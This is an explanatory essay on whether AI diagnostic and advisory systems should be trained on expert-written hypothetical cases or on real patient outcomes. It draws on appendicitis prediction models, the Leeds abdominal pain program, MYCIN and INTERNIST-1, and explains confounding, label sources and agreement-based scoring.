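# Training AI on expert-written hypothetical cases or on real outcomes

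## Where a training case and its right answer come from

AI systems that advise on medical treatment and other high-stakes decisions learn largely from cases. A case describes a situation, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, and comes with an answer that the developers treat as right. Some developers ask experts to make up cases and answer them. Others collect real people's records and use what later happened to those people as the answer. Medical researchers were comparing the two methods in the early 1970s, and developers of language models now face much the same choice.

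An eleven-year-old girl has pain low on the right side of her belly, a temperature of 37.8 °C, a white blood cell count of 13,800 per microlitre and an appendix that measures 8 mm across on ultrasound. A surgeon could invent this case and write "appendicitis, operate" as the right answer. The same case could also come from a chart in a hospital archive. The chart would list her findings, probably with gaps, and record that the admitting doctor suspected appendicitis, a surgeon removed the appendix, and a pathologist examined it under a microscope and found nothing wrong with it.

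The girl is a made-up example, but her measurements are the medians for children with appendicitis at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, reported in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Diagnosis, Management and Severity* (Marcinkevics, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2021). Her normal appendix is also plausible. *Negative Appendicectomy Rate and Surgery Despite Negative Triple-Screen Inflammatory Markers in Children* (Pun and Aydemir, 2026) reports that 64 of the 302 appendices (21.2%) removed from children and sent to pathology at one English hospital were normal. For patients of all ages, *Evaluating the Negative Appendicectomy Rate* (Lau, Tee and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 18.4% at another English hospital trust and cites an international average of about 13%.

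### Two questions that people run together

The description of a training case and its right answer can come from different sources, so sorting cases into made-up and real ones is not enough. The patient may be hypothetical or recorded. Either way, the answer may be an expert's judgement, a note of what the doctors did, or a note of what happened afterwards. A real patient's chart, for example, may have a doctor's diagnosis as its answer, which is still an opinion.

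Researchers do not always keep track of where their right answers come from. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a study of how machine-learning papers report their training data, found many medical papers that took diagnoses from patients' records as the right answers. Some of the papers never mentioned that a person had made the diagnosis.

| Where the answer comes from | Hypothetical case | Recorded case |
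|---|---|---|
| An expert's judgement | A surgeon makes up a girl with belly pain and answers "appendicitis" | A surgeon reads a real girl's chart and answers "appendicitis" |
| What the doctors did | A language model turns a real chart into a new patient and keeps the entry "operated" | The chart shows that a surgeon operated |
| What happened afterwards | A program generates a patient from hospital statistics, including whether she recovers | The pathologist reports a normal appendix |

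Invented patients have no outcomes of their own, so the cases in the bottom left cell take theirs from real records. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FairPlay, which generates artificial patients from real hospital records so that models can better predict deaths in under-represented groups.

A single dataset can also mix several cells. In Regensburg, only the 165 children who had surgery could have a pathologist's finding. Marcinkevics and colleagues diagnosed the other 265 by rule, counting a child as having appendicitis if either of two standard symptom scores reached 4 and the appendix measured at least 6 mm. This rule supplied 62% of the diagnoses, and the scores and measurement it used were also among the model's inputs. The best model scored 0.96 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random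 child with the disease above a random child without it (0.5 is guessing). Without ultrasound data it scored 0.85, and the researchers concluded that ultrasound is crucial for diagnosis. It may well be, but some of that drop is probably because an ultrasound measurement had helped to define the answer.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every set of "true" answers is a human construction, including measurements. Appendicitis partly supports this claim, because surgeons surveyed in 39 countries disagreed about what counts as an unnecessary appendix removal. Still, a pathologist's report can contradict the surgeon who operated, which can't happen when the surgeon's own opinion is used as the answer.

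### How a system learns from a case

The answer attached to a case is its label. In this report, an "expert label" is an expert's judgement, and an "outcome label" records a later event, such as death, recovery or a finding at surgery. During training, a program predicts the label, compares its prediction with the supplied label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. If the labels are one radiologist's readings of scans, the program may learn to reproduce that radiologist's opinion, as *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) points out.

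Language models first learn from enormous quantities of general text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on chosen examples to change how they behave. People used to write or select those examples, but according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), other models now frequently generate them, which shifts the burden of checking for bias onto the model that generated them. In reinforcement learning, the model tries an answer or an action and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like a label, a reward can come from an opinion or a result; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from those based on checkable correctness, as in mathematics.

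Whatever the method, a system does best on cases like those it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones it is used on. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) tested the Regensburg models on records from a hospital in Düsseldorf. Surgeons there had operated on 80.5% of the children, compared with 38.4% in Regensburg, and the appendix was visible on ultrasound in 24.3%, compared with 64.5%. The AUROC of the best diagnostic model fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Adding most of the Düsseldorf cases to the training data raised it only to 0.87. All the cases in both datasets were real patients, so training on recorded cases does not prevent distribution shift.

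### Confounding, and what a coin toss does about it

Of the 165 Regensburg children who had surgery, 51 had a gangrenous or perforated appendix. None of the 265 children who did not have surgery was recorded as having one. The difference arose because surgeons operate on the sickest children and because the researchers counted every child without surgery as uncomplicated, not because surgery perforates appendices. Confounding is distortion that occurs when something that influences the choice of treatment also influences the result. When that something is how ill the patient is, doctors call it confounding by indication.

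A made-up example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% in mildly ill ones. A hospital has 100 patients of each kind, and its doctors give the drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones.

- Of the 100 patients who get the drug, 25 die: 24 severe cases and 1 mild one.
- Of the 100 who do not, 16 die: 8 severe cases and 8 mild ones.

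The drug helps everybody and looks deadly. A system that learned from these records without allowing for severity would advise against it.

If a coin toss instead decides who gets the drug, half of the severe cases and half of the mild cases get it. The death rate is then 17.5% with the drug and 25% without it, which shows the drug's benefit. The toss is unrelated to how ill anyone is, so the treated and untreated groups have, on average, the same mix of severe and mild cases. They also match, on average, on everything else that existed before treatment, including things nobody recorded. Statistical adjustment of ordinary records can correct for severity too, but only to the extent that severity was recorded.

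### Training is not testing

Developers can train a system on hospital outcomes and test it on vignettes, short written cases with an agreed answer, or do the reverse. A wrong label changes the system's behavior if it is in the training set, and people's beliefs about the system if it is in the test set. If the same experts supply the labels for both sets, the system scores better on the test by copying their mistakes.

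The usual score on such tests is concordance, the share of cases in which the system gives the same answer as the experts. It is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the right answer was an expert's reading of the same image the model received. Only six checked the model against independent evidence suited to detecting the disease, such as a three-dimensional scan. A high score in the other studies may reflect real skill, but a model that repeated all of the expert's mistakes would score just as well.

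### How hypothetical cases mislead

An expert's answer may be wrong or inconsistent. Högberg and colleagues note that radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Slides from the National Academies describe a case in which experts missed something visible in the image. Radiologists' severity grades for knee X-rays explained 9% of the racial gap in reported knee pain, while a model trained on patients' own pain reports, using the same kind of X-rays, explained 43%. These cases came from real patients, but an expert who invents a patient has the same blind spots, and there is no real patient's report to reveal the error.

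**An unrepresentative mix.** Whoever writes a set of cases also decides, perhaps without noticing, how common each disease is in it. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of children with appendicitis and 20% of children without it. If half the children in the set have appendicitis, a child with the symptom has an 80% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where one child in ten has appendicitis, the chance is only 31% (8 children with appendicitis for every 18 without it). A system trained on the set would therefore learn to diagnose appendicitis too often, even if every case were medically accurate.

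Experts who write cases include the details they think matter and state them clearly. Hospital notes are messier, and a model trained only on tidy cases gets no practice with them. *PAINT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had three language models read medical exam questions and clinical texts and decide whether each text mentioned pain and whether the patient was in pain. The models failed to agree on 7–11% of the exam questions and on as many as 31.8% of the records in a Brazilian hospital collection.

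### How outcome data mislead

Confounding is the most serious problem, and sometimes a treatment decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. Nobody knows whether 1,429 of them would have woken up, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another fatal event, such as organ failure, intervened. If developers count all those deaths as failures to recover, the model largely learns to predict when doctors stopped treatment.

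Leaving these patients out does not solve the problem. Of the 1,068 who remained, 726 recovered, and a model trained on them alone gave the missing patients much higher chances of recovery than experts did, with an average difference of 41 percentage points. Shen and colleagues then used the experts' estimates as labels for the missing patients. In the version that gave those estimates the most weight, and also gave more weight to known bad outcomes, the gap shrank to 5 points. But its probabilities for patients with known outcomes became very poor. Its Brier score, the average squared error of a probability, rose from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" for everybody. AUROC barely changed (0.882 and 0.884), so a developer who checked only that would have seen no difference between the two models. It is also unknown whether the experts were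 right about the missing patients, since they may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment.

Outcome data can also measure the wrong thing. A proxy outcome is an easily measured substitute for the result one cares about, such as the cost of care used to measure illness, or a thumbs-up used to measure good advice. A recorded diagnosis is often a proxy for disease. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on assessing clinical AI, warns that records will understate disease in a group of patients who have had less access to diagnostic tests. A model that repeats this error will look accurate when it is scored against those records.

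Records of real outcomes can also be out of date. Lau and colleagues cite an analysis in which the share of removed appendices that were normal fell from 21.5% before CT scanning to about 10% once it was widespread. Records from before the change describe decisions that doctors now make differently. Old records are hard to avoid for the outcomes that matter most. For example, ten-year survival can be measured only in patients who fell ill at least ten years ago.

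### Why anyone makes cases up

IBM invented patients to train Watson for Oncology, its system for advising on cancer treatment. There are sound reasons to do this even when real records are available.

One reason to write hypothetical cases is that real ones can be rare. Three years of admissions in Regensburg included 51 children with complicated appendicitis, and a surgeon could write that many hypothetical cases in days. Another reason is privacy, since hospitals cannot freely share charts. Privacy seems to be the lesser motive, at least in research on synthetic data (made-up material, now usually written by a language model). Of the 59 medical studies in the table compiled by Rao and colleagues, 40 made synthetic data to train on by itself, 15 made it to supplement real data, and only four list privacy as the purpose.

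Outcomes also take longer to get than an expert's answer to a written case, which can come the same afternoon. Outcomes for eye cancers may arrive months to years after diagnosis, according to *Uveal Melanoma Ground Truth Labeling in Machine Learning* (2026). In Regensburg, the researchers tried to follow up 86 children first treated without surgery. They reached 61 of them, after 28 months on average, and five of those had since had their appendix removed.

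Finally, some outcomes would be unethical to cause just to record them. A hospital cannot leave perforated appendices untreated to see what happens, or keep patients on life support for the sake of a dataset when their families object. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to behave well when it could do serious harm cannot wait for the harm to happen and then label it. This is one reason to train on invented dilemmas, as Anthropic does with its model Claude.

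## The Leeds abdominal pain program, run on patient records and on doctors' estimates

The work of collecting patient data also pushed the early builders of diagnostic programs towards experts. Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969), in *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, argued that computer diagnosis had made little difference to medicine largely because nobody had enough data in a usable form. A program needs to know how often each symptom occurs in each disease, and few hospitals could look that up. They proposed asking physicians to estimate these figures. If the physicians' estimates worked as well as counts from patients' charts, nobody would have to spend years collecting charts.

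The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program that works out the likely cause of sudden abdominal pain. In November 1972, Leaper and other members of the team published an experiment in which they ran it twice on the same 472 patients, once with frequencies counted from the records of 600 patients and once with frequencies estimated by six clinicians. In *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, a US Navy review of 58 studies of such programs, Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979) give the Leeds program's accuracy as 91.1% with the records and 82.2% with the estimates. That is 42 wrong diagnoses against 84, so using the clinicians' estimates doubled the errors. According to Hasman's later commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary.

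The six clinicians did not make up any patients, but they estimated how common things are, which anyone who makes up patients must also do. A surgeon who invents a hundred children with appendicitis has to decide how many of them vomit, and a program trained on those children will learn that number. The experiment isolates the effect of these estimates because everything else stayed the same between the two runs, which is rare in this field.

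### Bayes' theorem, with an example

The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(findings)

The left-hand side is the chance that a patient with these findings has the disease, which is what the doctor wants to know. P(disease), called the prior, is the share of all abdominal pain patients who have the disease, whatever their findings. P(findings | disease) is how often patients with the disease have those findings, and P(findings) is how often patients in general have them. P(findings) is the same for every disease on the list, so it doesn't affect which disease is most probable.

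This example is invented, except for the share of patients with each diagnosis. In a trial at Leeds, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain, meaning that doctors never found a cause. Suppose the records show a certain sign in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 30% of those with non-specific pain. The clinicians consider it a classic sign of appendicitis and guess 80% and 10%. Suppose a second finding occurs in 40% of patients with appendicitis and 60% of those with non-specific pain, and the clinicians estimate both rates correctly. The table follows 1,000 patients and leaves out those with any other disease.

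| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Chance of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 280 | 490 | 36% |
| Patients with the first sign, by the records | 168 | 147 | 53% |
| Patients with the first sign, by the guesses | 224 | 49 | 82% |
| Patients with both findings, by the records | 67 | 88 | 43% |
| Patients with both findings, by the guesses | 90 | 29 | 75% |

After the first sign, both versions of the program rank appendicitis first. The version that uses doctors' estimates is overconfident because one estimate is wrong, but a count of correct diagnoses would not show this. The second finding should make non-specific pain the more likely diagnosis. It does in the version that uses patient records, but the other version has given the first sign too much weight and still ranks appendicitis first. A surgeon who followed it would remove a healthy appendix. Wrong estimates can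 thus be harmless for most patients and still change the diagnosis in borderline cases.

The program gets the last two rows by multiplying the frequencies of the two findings. This is only correct if the findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, call this shortcut "Simple Bayes" and note that most computer diagnosis relied on it. Findings often occur together, as fever and a high white cell count do, and the program then counts nearly the same evidence twice.

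In practice the shortcut seems to do less damage than expected. CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with the Western General Hospital in Edinburgh to test several methods on records of 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. Simple Bayes picked the right one of nine diseases 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the centre's main method and 76% for consultants, the most senior doctors. Rogers and colleagues came to a similar view from the older literature. One researcher they cite ran ten statistical methods on one data set and found a spread of 13 percentage points, which he considered small beside the differences that other factors caused. So the choice of data probably mattered more at Leeds than the choice of formula.

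The Leeds team also used the 600 records to build artificial case histories. The patients are hypothetical, but the frequencies behind them are recorded ones, so a large batch of artificial appendicitis patients can show each sign about as often as real patients do. A surgeon writing cases from memory could easily get those frequencies wrong. But if a computer draws each finding separately, it will sometimes produce a combination that no real patient has, and it will lose any link between findings that the charts contained. It would also be a mistake to test a Simple Bayes program on patients made this way, because the program assumes that findings are unrelated within a disease, and drawing them separately makes that assumption true.

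### How the team knew the right diagnosis

The team had already tested the record-based program on 304 patients who came into the General Infirmary at Leeds during 1971. A registrar (a surgeon still in training) examined each patient. The researchers entered the registrar's findings into the computer and kept the computer's result from the doctors so that it could not affect treatment. Then they waited for the final diagnosis.

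For most diseases, the final diagnosis came from an operation, where the surgeon could see what was wrong. In a few patients, the doctors accepted other evidence, such as a very high blood level of the enzyme amylase as proof of pancreatitis. The final diagnosis was non-specific pain if the patient got better without anyone finding a cause, or if a surgeon operated and found nothing that explained the pain.

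The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, and often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The researchers counted as program errors eight patients whose diseases were not on its list and two whose findings the doctors could not agree on. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times, while the senior doctors did so 27 times. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported almost the same result in 1974 for 552 patients, with the computer right in 91.5% of cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%.

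These are mostly outcome labels, and they are good ones because they usually arrived within days and an operation could show that both the doctor and the program were wrong. The weakest label is non-specific pain, which covered 149 patients, almost half the total. It would have included a patient whose mild appendicitis settled by itself. The researchers also left out one hard case, a patient whose appendicitis was still in doubt after the operation.

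Abdominal pain also suits recorded data because the program had to name a disease the patient already had, and the doctors' choice of treatment could not change which disease that was. Confounding by indication, which can make a helpful drug look deadly, therefore hardly arises. It would have fully affected a program that learned from the same charts whether to operate.

The senior doctors' scores of 79.6% and 81.2% are close to the 82.2% that the program achieved with clinicians' estimates, though the groups of patients were not identical, so the comparison is only rough. A simple explanation is that the program did about as well as experienced clinicians because the estimates gave it clinicians' knowledge, along with their mistakes. To do much better than them, it needed information from the 600 charts that the clinicians didn't know.

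Part of the gap may have arisen because the patient records were local. The 600 recorded patients probably came from the same area as the 472 test patients. If so, the records reflected the local mix of diseases and the way local doctors examined people, while the clinicians may have been estimating what is true of patients in general. In that case, some of their estimates would have been wrong only for Leeds.

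### Two more comparisons, which disagree

Rogers and colleagues found two other groups that had compared records with estimates. In 1974, Birk and colleagues got 84% accuracy with medical records and less than 70% with physicians' estimates, a wider gap than at Leeds. In 1971, Gustafson and colleagues found that a program using subjective probabilities did as well as one using probabilities counted from records, and took less time and money to build. Gustafson had proposed using estimates two years earlier, so he had a stake in the result, but the Leeds team had just as much of a stake in its survey.

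Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the diagnoses were. In the studies that Rogers and colleagues tabulate, programs that judged whether the thyroid was underactive, normal or overactive were right 85% to 97% of the time. For abdominal pain, which has more possible diseases that are harder to tell apart, the range was 49% to 92%. When diseases look very different, a program will rank the right one first even if its frequencies are badly off, so estimates will seem as good as records. Birk's program was at the other extreme. It was one of only two in the review that covered a wide range of diseases, so the physicians had to estimate far more frequencies, presumably including many for diseases they rarely saw.

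The quality of the records also matters. Rogers and colleagues warn that charts written during ordinary care are often incomplete and hard to interpret, and a physician's estimate may well be as good as a count from a poor chart. The Leeds team collected its records more carefully. According to Hasman, it first checked whether different clinicians interpreted each question in the same way, dropped the questions on which they differed, and defined the rest precisely. The team might well have found a smaller gap with ordinary charts. Clinicians' estimates vary in quality too. The 1969 proposal was for "appropriately obtained" estimates, and physicians who work through a careful series of questions will probably do better than those who fill in a long table at the end of a shift.

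Even accurate patient records give unreliable frequencies for rare diseases, because they contain so few cases. Diverticular disease, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, accounted for four of the 304 patients in the Leeds trial. At that rate, 600 consecutive patients would include about eight with the disease, and a single unusual patient would shift every frequency calculated from them by 12 or 13 percentage points. A surgeon who has seen fifty cases could plausibly give better estimates from memory. Nobody in these three experiments seems to have tried the obvious compromise of using counts for the common diseases and estimates for the rare ones.

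Two results against one are weak support for a general rule. The Leeds result deserves the most weight, because the team tested the program on several hundred patients and had strong evidence of what was wrong with most of them. It supports the narrower conclusion that, when careful records exist and the diseases are hard to tell apart, experienced doctors' estimates of frequency are a poor substitute for counts.

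### The program in eight hospitals

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers and drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied its use in eight English hospitals with more than 250 doctors. They compared 4,075 patients from before the program arrived with 12,662 from afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, diagnosed correctly 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell from 313 a year to 174. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be chance.

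Only part of this improvement came from the program. In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. Accuracy was 45.7% at the start. It rose to 56.7% with only a printed form listing what to ask and examine, to 64.8% with the form and the computer, and to at least 68% in every hospital when doctors also received feedback on their own results. So the form alone added 11 points, and the computer added about eight more. Hasman suggests that the form helped because doctors who used it collected more of the relevant information.

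The design also weakens the evidence for the headline figure, because the researchers compared one period with a later one instead of assigning the program at random. They argued that it made little sense to randomise patients when the aim was to change the doctors. The patients in the two periods were similar in age, sex and diagnosis, but other changes in the hospitals over those years could still have affected the figure, as could people's tendency to try harder when watched. The researchers relied on a staggered introduction in four hospitals to correct for that tendency.

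The Leeds trial provides direct evidence that attention mattered. De Dombal and colleagues found that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial. After the trial closed in August 1972, it rose back towards the old level. They thought that doctors had benefited, at least in the short term, from constant feedback and from having to describe patients in terms a computer could use.

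The standard of correctness was also looser than in the first trial. Adams and colleagues counted a first diagnosis as right if it matched the diagnosis at discharge, and they followed patients only until discharge or death. A patient who went home with "non-specific pain" and turned out to have appendicitis a few days later could have been counted as correctly diagnosed. More patients went home in the later period. In the three hospitals that had the computer in the emergency department, doctors admitted 40.9% of patients with non-specific pain in the earlier period and 26.3% in the later one. Counting missed cases as correct might have inflated the rise in accuracy a little, but it can't explain the fall in burst appendices, which surgeons saw for themselves.

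This study was a much larger test of the program run on patient records, but none of the hospitals tried it with clinicians' estimates, so it doesn't show whether records work better than estimates. Doctors or research assistants ran the program on 5,739 patients whose final diagnosis was known, and its first choice was right in 3,911 of them, or 68.2%. Including the patients whom doctors had considered too obvious to enter would bring this to just over 70%. In the 1971 trial, which used a far smaller database, the program had been right in 91.8% of cases.

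### Why the records travelled badly

Some of that drop of more than 20 points probably came from having less experienced doctors examine the patients. The original trial used registrars' findings, and most of the doctors in the later study were more junior. If a doctor misses a tender spot or records one that isn't there, the program works from a wrong description of the patient, however good its frequencies are.

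The frequencies also change from place to place, and Hasman points to referral policy as a reason. If family doctors send almost everyone with belly pain to hospital, most of those patients will have nothing serious, but appendicitis will be much more common among them if the doctors send only the worrying cases. In the invented example above, swapping the two priors would raise the chance of appendicitis in a patient with the first sign from 53% to 78%. A program that used the old priors at the new hospital would be wrong about this patient even though its records were all accurate.

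Doctors in different hospitals also used the same words differently. Suppose one hospital's doctors write "rigid abdomen" only when the muscles are as hard as a board, and another's write it for any tensing. The phrase is then much weaker evidence in the second hospital, and the program has no way to detect this. Hasman considers this potentially dangerous and says the team had to do a great deal of extra work, such as training the clinicians, before the program worked well elsewhere. A doctor also had to judge whether the program was suitable for a patient, since it covered only a short list of diseases. Attempts to add others, such as gynaecological disorders, made it perform worse. Even where it did well, few doctors used it regularly. It took about five minutes per patient, which was too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day.

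Pooling records from 13 countries gave the later program more data but did not solve any of this. An average over many hospitals may not closely describe any one of them. The Regensburg appendicitis models had the same problem in Düsseldorf decades later.

Programs based on experts' knowledge may hold their accuracy better on patients from a new population. Rogers and colleagues cite two studies of psychiatric diagnosis, one by Fleiss and colleagues and one by Hirschfeld and colleagues, in which statistical programs lost accuracy on such patients. Decision trees, which lead the user through a fixed series of questions and are related to rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN, did better than the statistical programs on the new patients. Rogers and colleagues think this is because the rules in most decision trees do not come from any single population. The evidence is weaker than it looks,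 because psychiatry had no equivalent of the operation that confirmed the diagnosis in Leeds. The programs were scored on their agreement with clinicians, and even well-trained clinicians agreed with one another only moderately, averaging 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

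## MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the move from expert panels to patient outcomes

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, first for bacteria in the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to prescribe for these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work out which organisms were likely and choose drugs that worked against them.

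### Turning experts' knowledge into a program

MYCIN's knowledge came mainly from specialists in infectious disease, whose conclusions the team wrote down as if-then rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes this work, called knowledge engineering, as engineers helping experts build a system that other people consult. The team then ran patients' cases through the program and revised the rules whenever they found a problem. By 1973 they had done this with about a hundred cases, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*. In addition to expert opinion, the team drew on published case series and hundreds of hospital records.

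One of its rules is that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, rated 0.6, that it is Bacteroides, a kind of gut bacterium. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, an expert's rating of how strongly the findings support the conclusion, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN works backwards from the question of which organism is present. It looks up the rules that could answer the question and checks their conditions, asking the doctor for whatever it cannot deduce. Suppose the doctor is sure of all three findings, so Bacteroides gets 0.6. Another rule gives Bacteroides 0.7 if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the infection probably entered through the gut. If that rule also applies, MYCIN adds 70% of the remaining distance to certainty, which makes 0.6 + 0.7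 × 0.4 = 0.88.

At Leeds, using clinicians' estimates of frequencies had doubled the program's errors. MYCIN was less sensitive to its experts' numbers. When Clancey and Cooper, two members of the team, varied the certainty factors over a wide range, the program's decisions hardly changed. This was probably partly because MYCIN chose drugs to cover all the likely organisms, so the organisms' exact ranking made little difference. A wrong rule could do more damage than a wrong number, and it would be hard to spot. As *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out, such rules depend on a deeper understanding of disease that the rules leave out.

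INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered most of internal medicine and stored its knowledge as profiles of diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe more than 500 profiles, which took 15 person-years to produce. Each profile lists the findings that can occur in a disease, with an "evoking strength" and a "frequency" for each. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have it. Every finding also has an "import", from 1 to 5, which is how important it is to explain the finding in any patient. These numbers are judgements, because the medical literature rarely contained real figures.

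The program converts the numbers into points. A patient who might have alcoholic hepatitis could score as follows:

- A liver biopsy shows clumps of protein called Mallory bodies (evoking strength 3): +20.
- The patient has a history of alcoholism (evoking strength 2): +10.
- The patient has jaundice (evoking strength 1): +4.
- The patient has no fever, though most people with the disease do (frequency 4): −15.
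- The patient has one finding that the disease does not explain (import 3): −10.

The total is 9. When several diseases could explain the same findings, the program chooses the highest-scoring disease once it is at least 90 points ahead of the next. Until then, it asks more questions. Like the Simple Bayes formula used at Leeds, INTERNIST-1 double-counts linked findings, such as raised bile pigment in the blood and bile pigment in the urine.

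### Ten patients and eight judges

The Stanford team first asked five specialists from their own university to review MYCIN's advice on 15 cases, then repeated the exercise with ten specialists, half of them from elsewhere. Approval was about 75% in both studies, below the team's goal of at least 90%. But nobody knew what score a human expert would get, and the specialists knew they were assessing a computer, which may have made them stricter.

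*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same case summaries that MYCIN received. The researchers added what the patients' own doctors had prescribed, making ten prescriptions per patient. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

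| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Treatable infections missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (63%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (58%) | 0 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (58%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
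| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (43%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it led by only two ratings in a test of ten patients, so the safer conclusion is that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, later used the ratings to grade the judges' own recommendations against one another's, and half of the judges scored higher than MYCIN.

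The judges also often disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time. Together they accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about 50% of the time. Probably nobody could have reached the team's original target of 90% approval.

The team could have judged MYCIN by the organism the laboratory eventually found, or by whether the patient survived. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why they preferred to compare its advice with that of experts. Patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one, and a prescription is not bad just because the patient turns out to have an organism nobody could have expected. So the team accepted any advice that matched the experts' own, even if it might later prove mistaken.

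The results partly support this choice. The patients' own doctors missed no treatable infection, but they did so by prescribing heavily. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A specialist can consider the harm that unnecessary drugs can do, which a count of missed infections does not measure. MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone in the three cases where it did not win over a majority of the judges. Penicillin was effective against the organism each time, but at least half of the judges wanted broader treatment until the laboratory had a result. They may have been right, since the next patient with the same symptoms could have a different organism.

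### Mistakes that experts share

One of the ten patients had tuberculosis. Five of the ten prescribers, including two of the faculty specialists, gave the patient nothing that works against it. If those five had been the judges, they would probably have marked MYCIN's effective prescription as a mistake.

Suppose a panel of experts is wrong about 10 cases in 100. A program built from the same experts' knowledge repeats eight of those mistakes, gets the other two cases right, and makes five mistakes on cases the panel got right. The program is right in 87 cases but agrees with the panel in 93. A perfect program would agree with the panel in only 90, so scoring by agreement would rank it below the flawed one.

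Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If they are all wrong in the same 10%, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks, the majority is still wrong in 10%. The judges' disagreements over MYCIN at least showed that many of their answers were doubtful, but an error they all shared would have looked like a certain answer. Later studies of how often IBM's Watson for Oncology agreed with doctors have the same problem.

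Miller and colleagues had a better check for INTERNIST-1, which they tested on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 1969. In these articles an invited expert, the discussant, works through a real patient's case before the pathologists reveal their findings. The 19 test cases contained 43 major diagnoses, nearly all of which the pathologists could confirm. INTERNIST-1 correctly identified 25, the hospital's doctors 28 and the discussants 35. The program also made five firm diagnoses that were wrong, and in four of those situations the discussant had made a wrong diagnosis too. A panel of such experts might have let some of these errors pass.

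The score of 25 out of 43 still makes the program look better than it was, because the researchers went through 42 cases and left out 23 in which the program had no profile for at least one of the major diagnoses. A doctor with a new patient can't know in advance whether the disease is on the program's list. Miller and colleagues themselves concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

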